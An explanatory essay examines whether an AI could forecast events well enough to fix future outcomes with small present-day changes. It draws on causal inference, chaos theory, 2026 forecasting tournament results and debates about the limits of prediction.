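# Could an AI foresee the future and fix it with small changes now?

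## What does it mean to fix the future with a small change?

Forecasting means estimating what will happen, while planning means choosing an action to bring something about. Some people expect a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) to combine the two so well that it could survey the likely courses of events, choose one, and make it all but certain by changing a few things in the present, such as delaying a letter or preventing a meeting. Few of them state this view explicitly. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes a background assumption that a superintelligence, a machine with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, would have practically unlimited power. The paper traces part of this assumption's appeal to an old picture of the world as a mechanism whose future a good enough mind could compute.

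### The claim in exact terms

Write Y for the outcome, the feature of the future that the planner wants to fix, and u for the intervention. The claim is then that some u exists, small by a stated measure, for which

P(Y | do(u)) ≥ 0.99.

The left side means "the probability of Y if someone carries out u". The figure 0.99 is arbitrary and stands for "almost certain". The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), he starts from a model that has a rule for setting each variable's value. He finds the effect of do(x) by replacing the rule for the variable X with the constant x, leaving every other rule unchanged, and calculating the probability of Y in the altered model.

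As it stands, the formula is too easy to satisfy. Anyone can pull a fire alarm and be nearly sure of interrupting a meeting, and tomorrow's sunrise is nearly certain whatever an AI does. The interesting claim is that an AI could fix a wide range of outcomes that were well short of certain without u, including large ones such as who governs a country. The planner also has to find u beforehand. A small act that would have prevented some war may exist without anyone being able to identify it. The 0.99 must also be calibrated, which means that if an AI gives each of a hundred such plans a 99% chance of success, about ninety-nine should work.

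The difficulty of fixing Y depends on how specific Y is. Any intervention makes a broad outcome at least as probable as a narrower one inside it, since a candidate who wins with between 51% and 52% of the vote has also won. Broad outcomes can also stay predictable when narrow ones do not. Heninger and Johnson note that in simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion remain predictable after the particular motion no longer is, though in messier systems the statistics can also shift unpredictably. But breadth doesn't help a planner who wants to prevent the outcome. If democracy in some country is very likely to survive, its survival is easy to forecast but hard for a would-be dictator to prevent.

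Y may also refer to either a single date (a party wins next month's election) or a long period (the party stays in power for a century). For a long period, the small change's effect must outlast everything that might undo it, perhaps through lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely.

A "small" intervention can be one that changes few variables or one that changes each variable only slightly, and people tend to confuse the two. Replacing a head of state changes one variable a lot. Shifting each item by one place in the news that fifty million people see changes a great many variables slightly. Neither measure includes the work of choosing the intervention, which may be enormous even if the intervention itself takes a second.

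### Laplace's intelligence and Asimov's planners

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every body at one instant. It could work out the whole future and the whole past from a single formula. Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence. The physicist Jean Bricmont argues in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* (1996) that Laplace put the passage in a book about probability because people have to reason from incomplete knowledge. Laplace's intelligence foresees the future but does not act to change it.

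In Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* (1955), an organisation called Eternity stands outside time, inspects the centuries and edits them to increase human happiness. Its staff look for the Minimum Necessary Change, the smallest act that will produce the result they want. Mark R. Kelly, in Black Gate's *Eternity vs. Infinity*, recounts two of these. The technician Andrew Harlan prevents a war by jamming a car's clutch. Later he moves a container from one shelf to another aboard a spaceship, and a type of space drive disappears from history. Eternity needs a large staff to plan such small changes, including observers, sociologists and "Life-Plotters" who work out the possible lives of single individuals.

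A novel is not evidence, and Asimov gave these planners an advantage that no AI would have: they can visit the later century, see the result and revise it. Even so, their plans go wrong. Jo Walton, in *Time Control* (2010), takes the book's lesson to be that planners with such power will choose cautiously, however benevolent they are, and their changes end space flight every time. A rival planner from the far future, who can see many possible futures where the Eternals see only one, eventually brings down Eternity.

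### Determined, predictable and controllable

Even if the future is determined, it doesn't follow that a clever enough mind could predict it, or that a mind able to predict it could also control it. Laplace's picture makes it easy to draw both conclusions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as the thesis that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes how things go afterwards. Determinism differs from fate because what people do is among the causes of what follows, whereas a fated event happens whatever anyone does, which would make small changes pointless. Predictability concerns what some agent can work out, and for finite agents, according to the encyclopedia, it and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". Bricmont gives the example of a clock in a locked drawer, which runs regularly although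 nobody outside can tell where its hands point. Conversely, a physicist can predict very accurately how much of a lump of radium will remain in a thousand years, even if nothing determines when any particular atom decays.

According to the encyclopedia, mathematicians have also shown the stronger result that no intelligence embedded in a world remotely like this one could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. An AI would be such an intelligence, so it could not have complete foresight in Laplace's sense. It could still make good forecasts of selected outcomes, which is all the claim about small changes requires.

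Being able to predict an event doesn't mean being able to change it. Laplace describes how Alexis Clairaut calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on Halley's comet and announced that it would pass closest to the sun in about April 1759. The comet came, and nobody could have delayed it by even an hour. Laplace remarks that people who begged heaven to avert comets and droughts never prayed for the planets to stop, because they could see that it was futile. A thermostat, by contrast, can hold a room at 20 degrees without predicting the weather or whether someone will leave the door open.

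Engineers have a stricter term, controllability. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time. The definition does not limit the size of those inputs, so proving that a system is controllable does not show that small inputs are enough to steer it.

### Why a forecast does not tell a planner what to change

Suppose half of all international crises are severe and half are mild. Governments hold summits in 80% of the severe crises and 20% of the mild ones. War follows 30% of severe crises and 5% of mild ones, whether or not there was a summit. Two hundred crises then look like this:

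| | Severe crises | Wars among them | Mild crises | Wars among them | All crises ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 80 | 24 | 20 | 1 | 25 of 100 |
| No summit | 20 | 6 | 80 | 4 | 10 of 100 |

A forecaster who knows only whether a summit took place should put the chance of war at 25% if it did and 10% if it didn't, and will be perfectly calibrated. A planner who mistakes these numbers for the effects of summits will ban them and expect the rate of war to fall to 10%. The rate will stay at 17.5%, because half of the crises will still be severe (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%). Making summits compulsory everywhere would give the same rate. In Pearl's notation, P(war | summit) is 0.25, while P(war | do(summit)) is 0.175. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) draws the same distinction between the outcomes to expect when X happens to equal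 x and those to expect when someone sets X to x.

More data of the same kind would not help. In a hypothetical second world, crises do not differ in severity, and summits themselves raise the risk of war from 10% to 25%. The record of summits and wars would be identical to ours, but a ban on summits would work there. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that the effect of an intervention belongs to the causal model that generates the probabilities, and the probabilities alone may not reveal it. Extra knowledge sometimes can. A planner who has records of severity, and good reason to think nothing else influences both summits and wars, can compare crises of equal severity and recover the 17.5%. Pearl's rules determine whether observation can yield the answer for any given causal diagram, but in politics people usually disagree about the diagram itself.

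The mistake is easy to make even with excellent forecasts. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) argues that futarchy, a proposal to make decisions by consulting betting markets, makes this mistake. For example, a market on nuclear war might count only if the United States enforces a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Its price would reflect the danger of the no-fly zone, but also what the order revealed about the president's mood, and so about the other risks that president might take. The economist Robin Hanson, futarchy's best-known advocate, replied that prices settle on whichever conditional estimate wins bets, and that a decision-maker should want this estimate. Hanson had warned in 2013 that prices mislead when the decision-maker knows things the bettors do not. An AI that made its own decisions would have less of this trouble, since it would have access to the information behind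 them. But it would still have learned from records of other people's decisions, often made for reasons that nobody wrote down.

AI systems can also forecast the effects of an intervention directly, and they do it fairly well for modest ones. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked how large each effect would be. Vivalt counted only studies whose results appeared after a model's knowledge cut-off. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the median error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations (the usual unit for comparing effects across different outcomes). Guessing the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Astra's mean squared error was about half that of always guessing "no effect". But these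 studies measure average effects across groups of people, and researchers had already designed the programmes being tested. Finding the one act that would prevent a particular war is much harder, and no trial can check the answer.

### Acting once or correcting repeatedly

A planner can make one change and then leave things alone, which engineers call open-loop control. Or the planner can keep measuring and adjusting, as a thermostat does, which engineers call feedback or closed-loop control. People who believe in the power of small changes do not always specify which they mean, though the two differ greatly in difficulty.

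Laplace gave the example of a story passed through twenty witnesses, each 90% reliable. The chance that it arrives intact is 0.9^20, or about 12%. He applied this to the "moral sciences", where each inference follows from the last only with some probability and the errors accumulate. A plan that depends on twenty successive events, each 90% likely to go as intended, also has about a 12% chance of working. For the plan to have a 99% chance, each event would have to be about 99.95% likely to go as intended. But if the planner notices each failure and can retry once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan about 82% of the time. In real plans, some failures go unnoticed and others allow no second attempt, but the gain from a single retry at each step is still large.

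Several writers on complex systems favour correction. *The Implications of Interactions for Science and Philosophy* (2011) treats constant adaptation, as practised by living things, as the answer to limited predictability. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that when testing AI in a complex system, predictive accuracy matters less than whether a decision still improves things after other people have interpreted, altered and delayed it. Relying on repeated correction makes the claim that an AI could fix the future more believable, but also brings it closer to ordinary government. The planner has to stay in contact with the system and keep its ability to act, and a thousand small corrections may add up to a large change.

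### The sensitivity difficulty

A more basic problem with one-off changes is that small causes have large effects only in systems that are sensitive to them, and those systems are hard to predict.

Bricmont gives a toy example of chaos, which is behaviour that follows fixed rules but magnifies tiny differences in the starting state exponentially. Each step multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3718… becomes 0.718…, then 0.18…, with the next digit moving to the front each time. A planner can choose the leading digit twenty steps from now by changing the twenty-first digit today, which moves the number by less than 10⁻²⁰. But the planner has to know what the twenty-first digit is and be sure that no other disturbance of that size gets in. Each step multiplies both the change and the planner's uncertainty by ten, so a one-off change can settle the result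 only if the planner's uncertainty about the state is smaller than the change.

If the rule is instead "divide by ten", forecasting is trivial because every starting point heads towards zero, but a small change now has almost no effect later. To shift the result by 0.1 after twenty steps, the planner would need an initial push of 10¹⁹.

One way around this is to make repeated corrections, measuring again before the errors have grown. Another is to act on a system that is sensitive at one moment and stable afterwards, like a ball near the top of a ridge between two valleys. A slight push decides which valley the ball rolls into, and the slopes then keep it there. The planner has to know fairly exactly where the ball is, but only once, and need not foresee the rest of its path. People who believe an AI could fix the future with small changes have most reason to look for cases like this, and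 the mathematician John von Neumann's mid-century programme for steering the weather drew on a similar hope. We cannot work out from mathematics alone how often societies are in such a position, or whether anyone can tell at the time.

The claim, then, needs these conditions to hold together:

- The planner can forecast the chosen outcome well enough, at the chosen level of detail and over the chosen span of time.
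- The outcome is sensitive to some change that is small by the stated measure.
- The planner can tell in advance which change that is, and is able to make it.
- The effect lasts as long as it has to, or the planner can keep correcting.
- The plan still works when people notice, adapt or resist.

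## How well can AI forecast events, and is there a ceiling?

The first condition on that list, a good enough forecast, is the easiest to test, because anyone can score forecasters' published probabilities once the outcomes are known.

### Scoring a forecast

The day before the US Senate elections of November 2026, forecasters at the company Good Judgment, which calls them superforecasters for their unusually good records, gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning Iowa. Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a bet serves as a probability, put him at 43%. Turek won. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23 and the market scored (1 − 0.43)² = 0.32.

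If Turek had lost, the market would have scored better, 0.18 against 0.27. One race is weak evidence of who forecasts well, so scorers average over many. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market. Those averages count Alaska, then undecided, as a Democratic win. With a Republican win, they would be 0.108 and 0.130.

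Calibration is separate from the ability to tell which events will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 60% chance, and 60 of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which 40 won't happen. Their average Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Now suppose a second forecaster gives 60 of those events a 90% chance, and 54 of them happen. The second forecaster gives the other 40 a 15% chance, and 6 of them happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a much better score of about 0.105.

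A planner who wants to be 99% sure of an outcome needs forecasts even more extreme than the second kind. If the best available forecast is 60%, the planner has to find better information or an action that changes the odds.

### How an AI system makes a forecast

A chatbot will give a probability for almost any event when asked, but the systems that win forecasting contests use the same kind of language model in a process with more steps. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes one such system, Cassi. It first generates sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves recent material and filters out anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models make forecasts from the remaining material, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

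Metaculus, a website where people and programs forecast public events, has used much the same prompt for its own simple bots since 2024. The prompt contains the question, the exact rules for settling it and a summary of the news. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

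Some systems correct forecasts for the models' habitual biases. Bridgewater's *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses a supervising agent to reconcile conflicting forecasts, then adjusts the result statistically. For example, if events that a model gives an 80% chance happen 90% of the time, this kind of adjustment raises its later 80% forecasts to about 90%.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked one such system, FutureSearch's forecaster, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes for $8. Its main reason was that several hard things would all have to succeed, including treatments for more than 200 viruses, clinical trials and wide public uptake. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, and forecasters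 who read the same literature may share its mistakes.

AI's clearest advantage over human forecasters is speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He says Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A year earlier, he had written that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind.

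### The contests of 2026

Metaculus runs the cleanest comparison, a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Developers' bots and ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions over the same months, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. In spring 2026, both groups answered 99 of the same questions, drawn from a pool that included questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the comparison by their results on other questions, so a bot could not be selected because of a lucky run on the shared ones.

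The score depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities. A gap of 20 points is like one team giving the true answer 61% when the other gave it 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average for every season so far:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
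|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots showed no clear improvement against the professionals in the first four seasons, but most of the gap then disappeared within a year. The summer gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), as is the change since spring, so it is not yet clear whether the bots are still gaining. The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in summer, down from nine in spring. The bots do better as a small team because their separate errors partly cancel, but adding weak bots undoes this. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

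The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest of about fifty questions, open to both people and bots. A bot by Preseen came third in spring 2026. A much simpler bot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search, came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions, according to Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026*. Metaculus users then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot did win, becoming the first AI to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, and de Neufville compares these tournaments to exhibition matches.

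The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict counts, and half from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026 the institute could not statistically distinguish the superforecasters' median from the top systems, which were from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi ranked slightly above that median on the market questions, which no earlier system had done. A year earlier, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) had found that leading models were still worse than expert forecasters and perhaps level with the average user of a forecasting site.

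The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts once, in July 2024. To compare them with later AI systems, the institute statistically adjusts for question difficulty, a method it concedes becomes less reliable with time. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment's Warren Hatch objects that the superforecasters and the newer AI systems have not answered any of the same questions. He wants a contest in which both sides have the same questions, start time and information. FutureEval comes close, but Hatch does not count Metaculus's professionals as superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the people in the 2024 exercise worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise as a team. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection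 about the questions is correct and the institute accepts the facts behind it.

A second problem is that ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price in the market half of the test, so a system can do respectably by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores of 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None demonstrably beat it once he allowed for having run 527 tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. He also found that the institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on an index where copying the price earns 70.9 and always answering 50% earns 50. Those baselines lack the research tools of the best systems, so the result doesn't transfer to Cassi, but it does show how much of a respectable score can come from other people's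 judgement.

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are about as good as the best people. Crowds and markets are a reasonable guide to how accurate that is in absolute terms, since the leading AI and human forecasters score close to them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. In Dominus's data, the market price has an average Brier score of 0.077, where 0 is perfect. The score is low partly because half of the questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so they were nearly settled when the forecasters made their predictions. Forecasts on such questions are of little use to a planner,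 since the outcomes worth fixing are mostly still open.

### Forecasts over years and decades

FutureEval's questions all resolve within a season or so. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* similarly notes that most of the ForecastBench questions resolved by early 2026 were short-range and rich in data, while the longer ones were still pending. No AI has yet had time to prove it can make the forecasts someone would need to choose a country's government for the next thirty years.

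Old questions are a poor test of how well today's systems forecast decades ahead, because a model trained on text from the 2020s has, for example, been trained on accounts of how the Cold War ended. Researchers can limit the test to events after a model's training data ends, as Vivalt did with economics studies, but that only allows forecasts of months or perhaps a year or two. To test longer forecasts, they would have to train a capable model on old text alone, or wait for the events to happen.

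Human experts have a discouraging record at forecasting. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock then collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Simple statistical rules beat the experts, whose accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast events about five years away.

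Forecasts are more accurate on some slow-moving questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about which states would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons, and some of their advantage survived over the long horizons. They had no advantage on borders, where accuracy also fell faster. The researchers had chosen these subjects because change in them is rare, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success. A forecaster can score well on such questions by predicting that most things will stay as they are, but that prediction is of limited help to someone trying to change them.

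Most other long-range forecasts have hardly any track record. Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019) reviewed past exercises that looked ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with. Because few people have made long-range forecasts that anyone could check, the evidence doesn't show that such forecasting is impossible.

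A recent case suggests that a forecast's accuracy depends on its subject as well as how far ahead it looks. In 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the near future. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checked the essay and found that its technical forecasts mostly held up, including chatbots that reason in writing and the rough size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of its political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts failed. One essay by one author is weak evidence, but the pattern fits Nardo's explanation that AI capabilities had followed steady trends, while politics has few.

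Alexander faced the same lack of a track record when he asked two AI forecasters about a treaty he supports, in which the United States and China would slow AI development and verify compliance through cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems were probably unreliable on this question, but admitted that he was rejecting their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged him. He may be right, but nobody has the accuracy scores needed to tell.

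### Is there a ceiling?

Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out today, the right probability for some event is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% will get an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% will average 0.22. The extra 0.01 is the second forecaster's own mistake, (0.7 − 0.6)². The other 0.21 is irreducible error, which no amount of cleverness removes without new information. Writing P for the best available probability and f for the forecast, the general rule is

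expected Brier score = (f − P)² + P(1 − P).

Better reasoning reduces the first term, while the second falls only when someone obtains information that moves P towards 0 or 1. A system that can read everything may therefore reduce the second term a little by finding facts that people had overlooked. But some of what decides an event may be impossible to learn beforehand, for instance because chaos magnifies details too small to measure.

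*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses "predictability" to mean the upper limit of prediction accuracy, and points out that estimating this limit tells researchers whether a better method is worth pursuing. The limit is hard to estimate in world politics because a forecaster's score combines the error a better method could remove with the error no method could. If the best professionals average an error score of 0.12, nobody can tell from the scores whether the lowest achievable average is 0.11 or 0.05.

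In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think few real-world tasks resemble chess, where human limitations left machines a lot of room to do better. In other tasks, including forecasting, they think the error is mostly irreducible and people are already near the limit.

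When they wrote this in April 2025, the bots were losing to the professionals by about 20 points per question. They predicted the near-tie of summer 2026, but bots that were steadily improving would also nearly tie with humans on their way past them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions, which is also compatible with both views. Results from the next year or two should be more informative.

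Daniel Reeves expects a ceiling not far above the human level. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he draws on a 2010 study he co-wrote, which compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film takings. The markets won only narrowly, with a typical error about 3% smaller for sport and 6% smaller for films. Reeves concludes that most of the events people care about are roughly as hard to predict as next month's weather. Even a much better forecaster could do little more than give the stronger team its 60% chance of winning.

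Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that these percentages look small because of what they measure. In the football data, switching from the simple model to the market improved predictions half as much as learning which teams were playing and how good they were. Sports leagues also use salary caps and drafts to keep matches close, which makes sport unusually hard to predict. Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated this objection and rechecked the games between winning and losing teams. The market's typical error there was 13.0 points, against 13.5 for a model using only the teams' records and home advantage. Alexander isn't persuaded, because the sports markets beat a constant 50% forecast by only 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13.

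That comparison shows that a limit found in sport does not apply to geopolitics. It shows little about how much better than the professionals a forecaster could be. Part of their 0.13 comes from easy questions that any sensible person gets right, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month (his example).

Alexander then tries to estimate that room with three analogies, which he calls anchors. On his scale, the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35, and perfect foresight 100. Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. For each anchor, he works out how high AI might score and what that would mean for an event that a good prediction market puts at 50% and that does happen.

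| Anchor: AI's final lead over the best people equals… | AI's final score | AI's average probability for the event |
|---|---|---|
| the lead of prediction markets over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| the lead of Samotsvety over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| the lead of the best chess programs over top players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander's chess anchor is based on the handicap computers can give human players. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put the human back ahead. Programs can now give away about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three because programs may still be improving. He treats three pawns as worth three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he adds three times the gap between Samotsvety and Metaculus's professionals.

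He calls the calculation napkin maths, and some of it came from AI models. The chess comparison seems the weakest of the three. Both players can see the whole board, so chess strength measures only reasoning, whereas forecasters are also limited by missing facts. The human shortfall in chess therefore gives evidence about the first term of the formula above but almost none about the second.

Even the highest of these figures, 62%, is far below 99%, but it is an average that two very different forecasters could produce. Suppose the market probability is 50% on every question. One forecaster is a calibrated AI that answers 75% on half the questions and 25% on the other half, so its answers average 62.5% on the events that happen. The other knows the result for certain on about a quarter of the questions and answers 50% on the rest, which also averages about 62% on the events that happen. The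 second would be very useful to a planner that needs near-certainty, because the planner could confine itself to the outcomes it could foresee, while the first would be no use. The tournaments publish little besides average scores, which don't distinguish between the two.

Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. Reeves expects AI forecasting to become slightly superhuman in the next couple of years, though he allows that an actual superintelligence might go further. He doesn't think a plateau in forecasting would support Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view of AI, because he expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things. He considers forecasting somewhat like Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, where a machine's failure to beat people would reveal nothing about its abilities.

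### Can anyone model a complex system well enough?

The philosophers Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a more sweeping argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Computers run models, they say, and nobody can adequately model a complex system such as a human being or a society, because such systems are non-ergodic. This reasoning applies to forecasting too.

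In an ergodic process, one case followed for long enough shows the same averages as many cases at a single moment. Ole Peters's work on economics includes an example of a process that lacks this property. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance. The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. Over many rounds, a single player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. A few lucky players end up with nearly all the money, while almost everyone else's wealth falls towards zero.

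They add that machine learning minimises error on past data and relies on the future coming from the same distribution. In a non-ergodic world the distribution changes, so a low training error "provides no guarantee as to future performance".

That much is right, but a forecast can succeed without a guarantee. It is easy to forecast, for example, that about 86% of players in the gamble will have less than they started with after a hundred rounds. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple case does not generalise to real complex systems, and they may be right that no forecast for a society can be so exact. Still, polls are informative even though elections differ from one another, because a forecaster only needs some regularities to last for the period of the forecast.

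The tournaments are a fair test of the argument, and a better one than the software and knowledge tests that Landgrebe and Smith criticise. They object that many models have seen the answers to those tests in training, which can't happen with an election that hasn't taken place. They also expect tests with constantly renewed, unseen material to show that machines can't cope with new situations, while the human brain can. FutureEval renews its questions every season, and machines now match skilled people on them.

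Landgrebe and Smith can answer that their claim concerns the total behaviour of a complex system, and they grant that partial models work for limited purposes. Estimating the probability of one outcome a few months away needs only a partial model. Partial models could also be enough for choosing small changes now to fix the future, provided that they include the variables that matter and that those variables keep behaving as before. That becomes much less likely over decades, and the poor record of long-range forecasts is consistent with Landgrebe and Smith's doubts.

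### Predicting a single life

Many of the small changes people imagine work through one person, who misses a train or changes jobs. Planning such a change means forecasting individual lives, and the largest test of that produced poor predictions. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this test, the Fragile Families Challenge. In it, 160 teams worked with data from an American study that had followed more than 4,000 families since a child's birth. The teams had almost 13,000 variables covering the years up to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. The organisers scored the entries against results they had withheld.

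The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). The winning machine-learning methods did little better than a standard regression on four variables that experts chose.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families at length. They divide the error into two parts. One comes from having too few examples for an algorithm to learn from, since several thousand families is a small dataset for machine learning. The other is irreducible given the data. Some of it comes from events after the last survey, and some from things the survey didn't ask about or measured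 badly. More families would reduce the first part and better questions would reduce some of the second, but neither would reveal events that hadn't happened yet.

Richer records do improve forecasts of some outcomes. In *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a model similar to a language model on Danish registers of people's work, income and health. The model predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and it was right about 78% of the time in a sample where half of them did. Death at those ages is much rarer in the general population. If 2% of people die in four years and the model has the same error rate for people who die and people who survive, only about 7% of the deaths it predicts will happen. An insurer could still forecast the total number of deaths among a hundred thousand such people quite closely,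 but an accurate total doesn't help with a plan that depends on what one particular official does next spring.

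## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted?

Better records would improve some forecasts of people's lives, as well as forecasts of chaotic systems. But each improvement extends the forecast of a chaotic system by surprisingly little time, and some systems may be impossible to predict past a certain date, however good the records are.

### How errors grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran part of a computer simulation of the weather so that he could extend it. He started from a printout that showed only three decimal places, although the machine calculated with six. Lorenz expected the two runs to stay recognisably alike, but after about a month of simulated time the new weather no longer resembled the old, according to the American Institute of Physics history *Chaos in the Atmosphere* (2024). In 1963 he published an analysis of equations like those forecasters might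 use. He found that all the solutions were unstable and concluded that precise forecasts very far ahead seemed impossible.

Suppose a forecaster's starting error is δ, and errors grow at a constant rate λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After time t the error is δe^(λt). The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the predictability horizon:

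T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day. Measurements a thousand times more accurate then extend the horizon by ln(1,000)/0.35 days, or about 20 days. Each further 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement, so extending the horizon by 60 days requires measurements a billion times more accurate.

A more intelligent forecaster can reduce δ by designing better instruments or by working out more of the starting state from the same readings. But because the prediction time depends on the logarithm of δ, even a huge reduction in δ adds only a modest amount of time. Correcting mistakes in the forecaster's model also helps, but only until the model is right.

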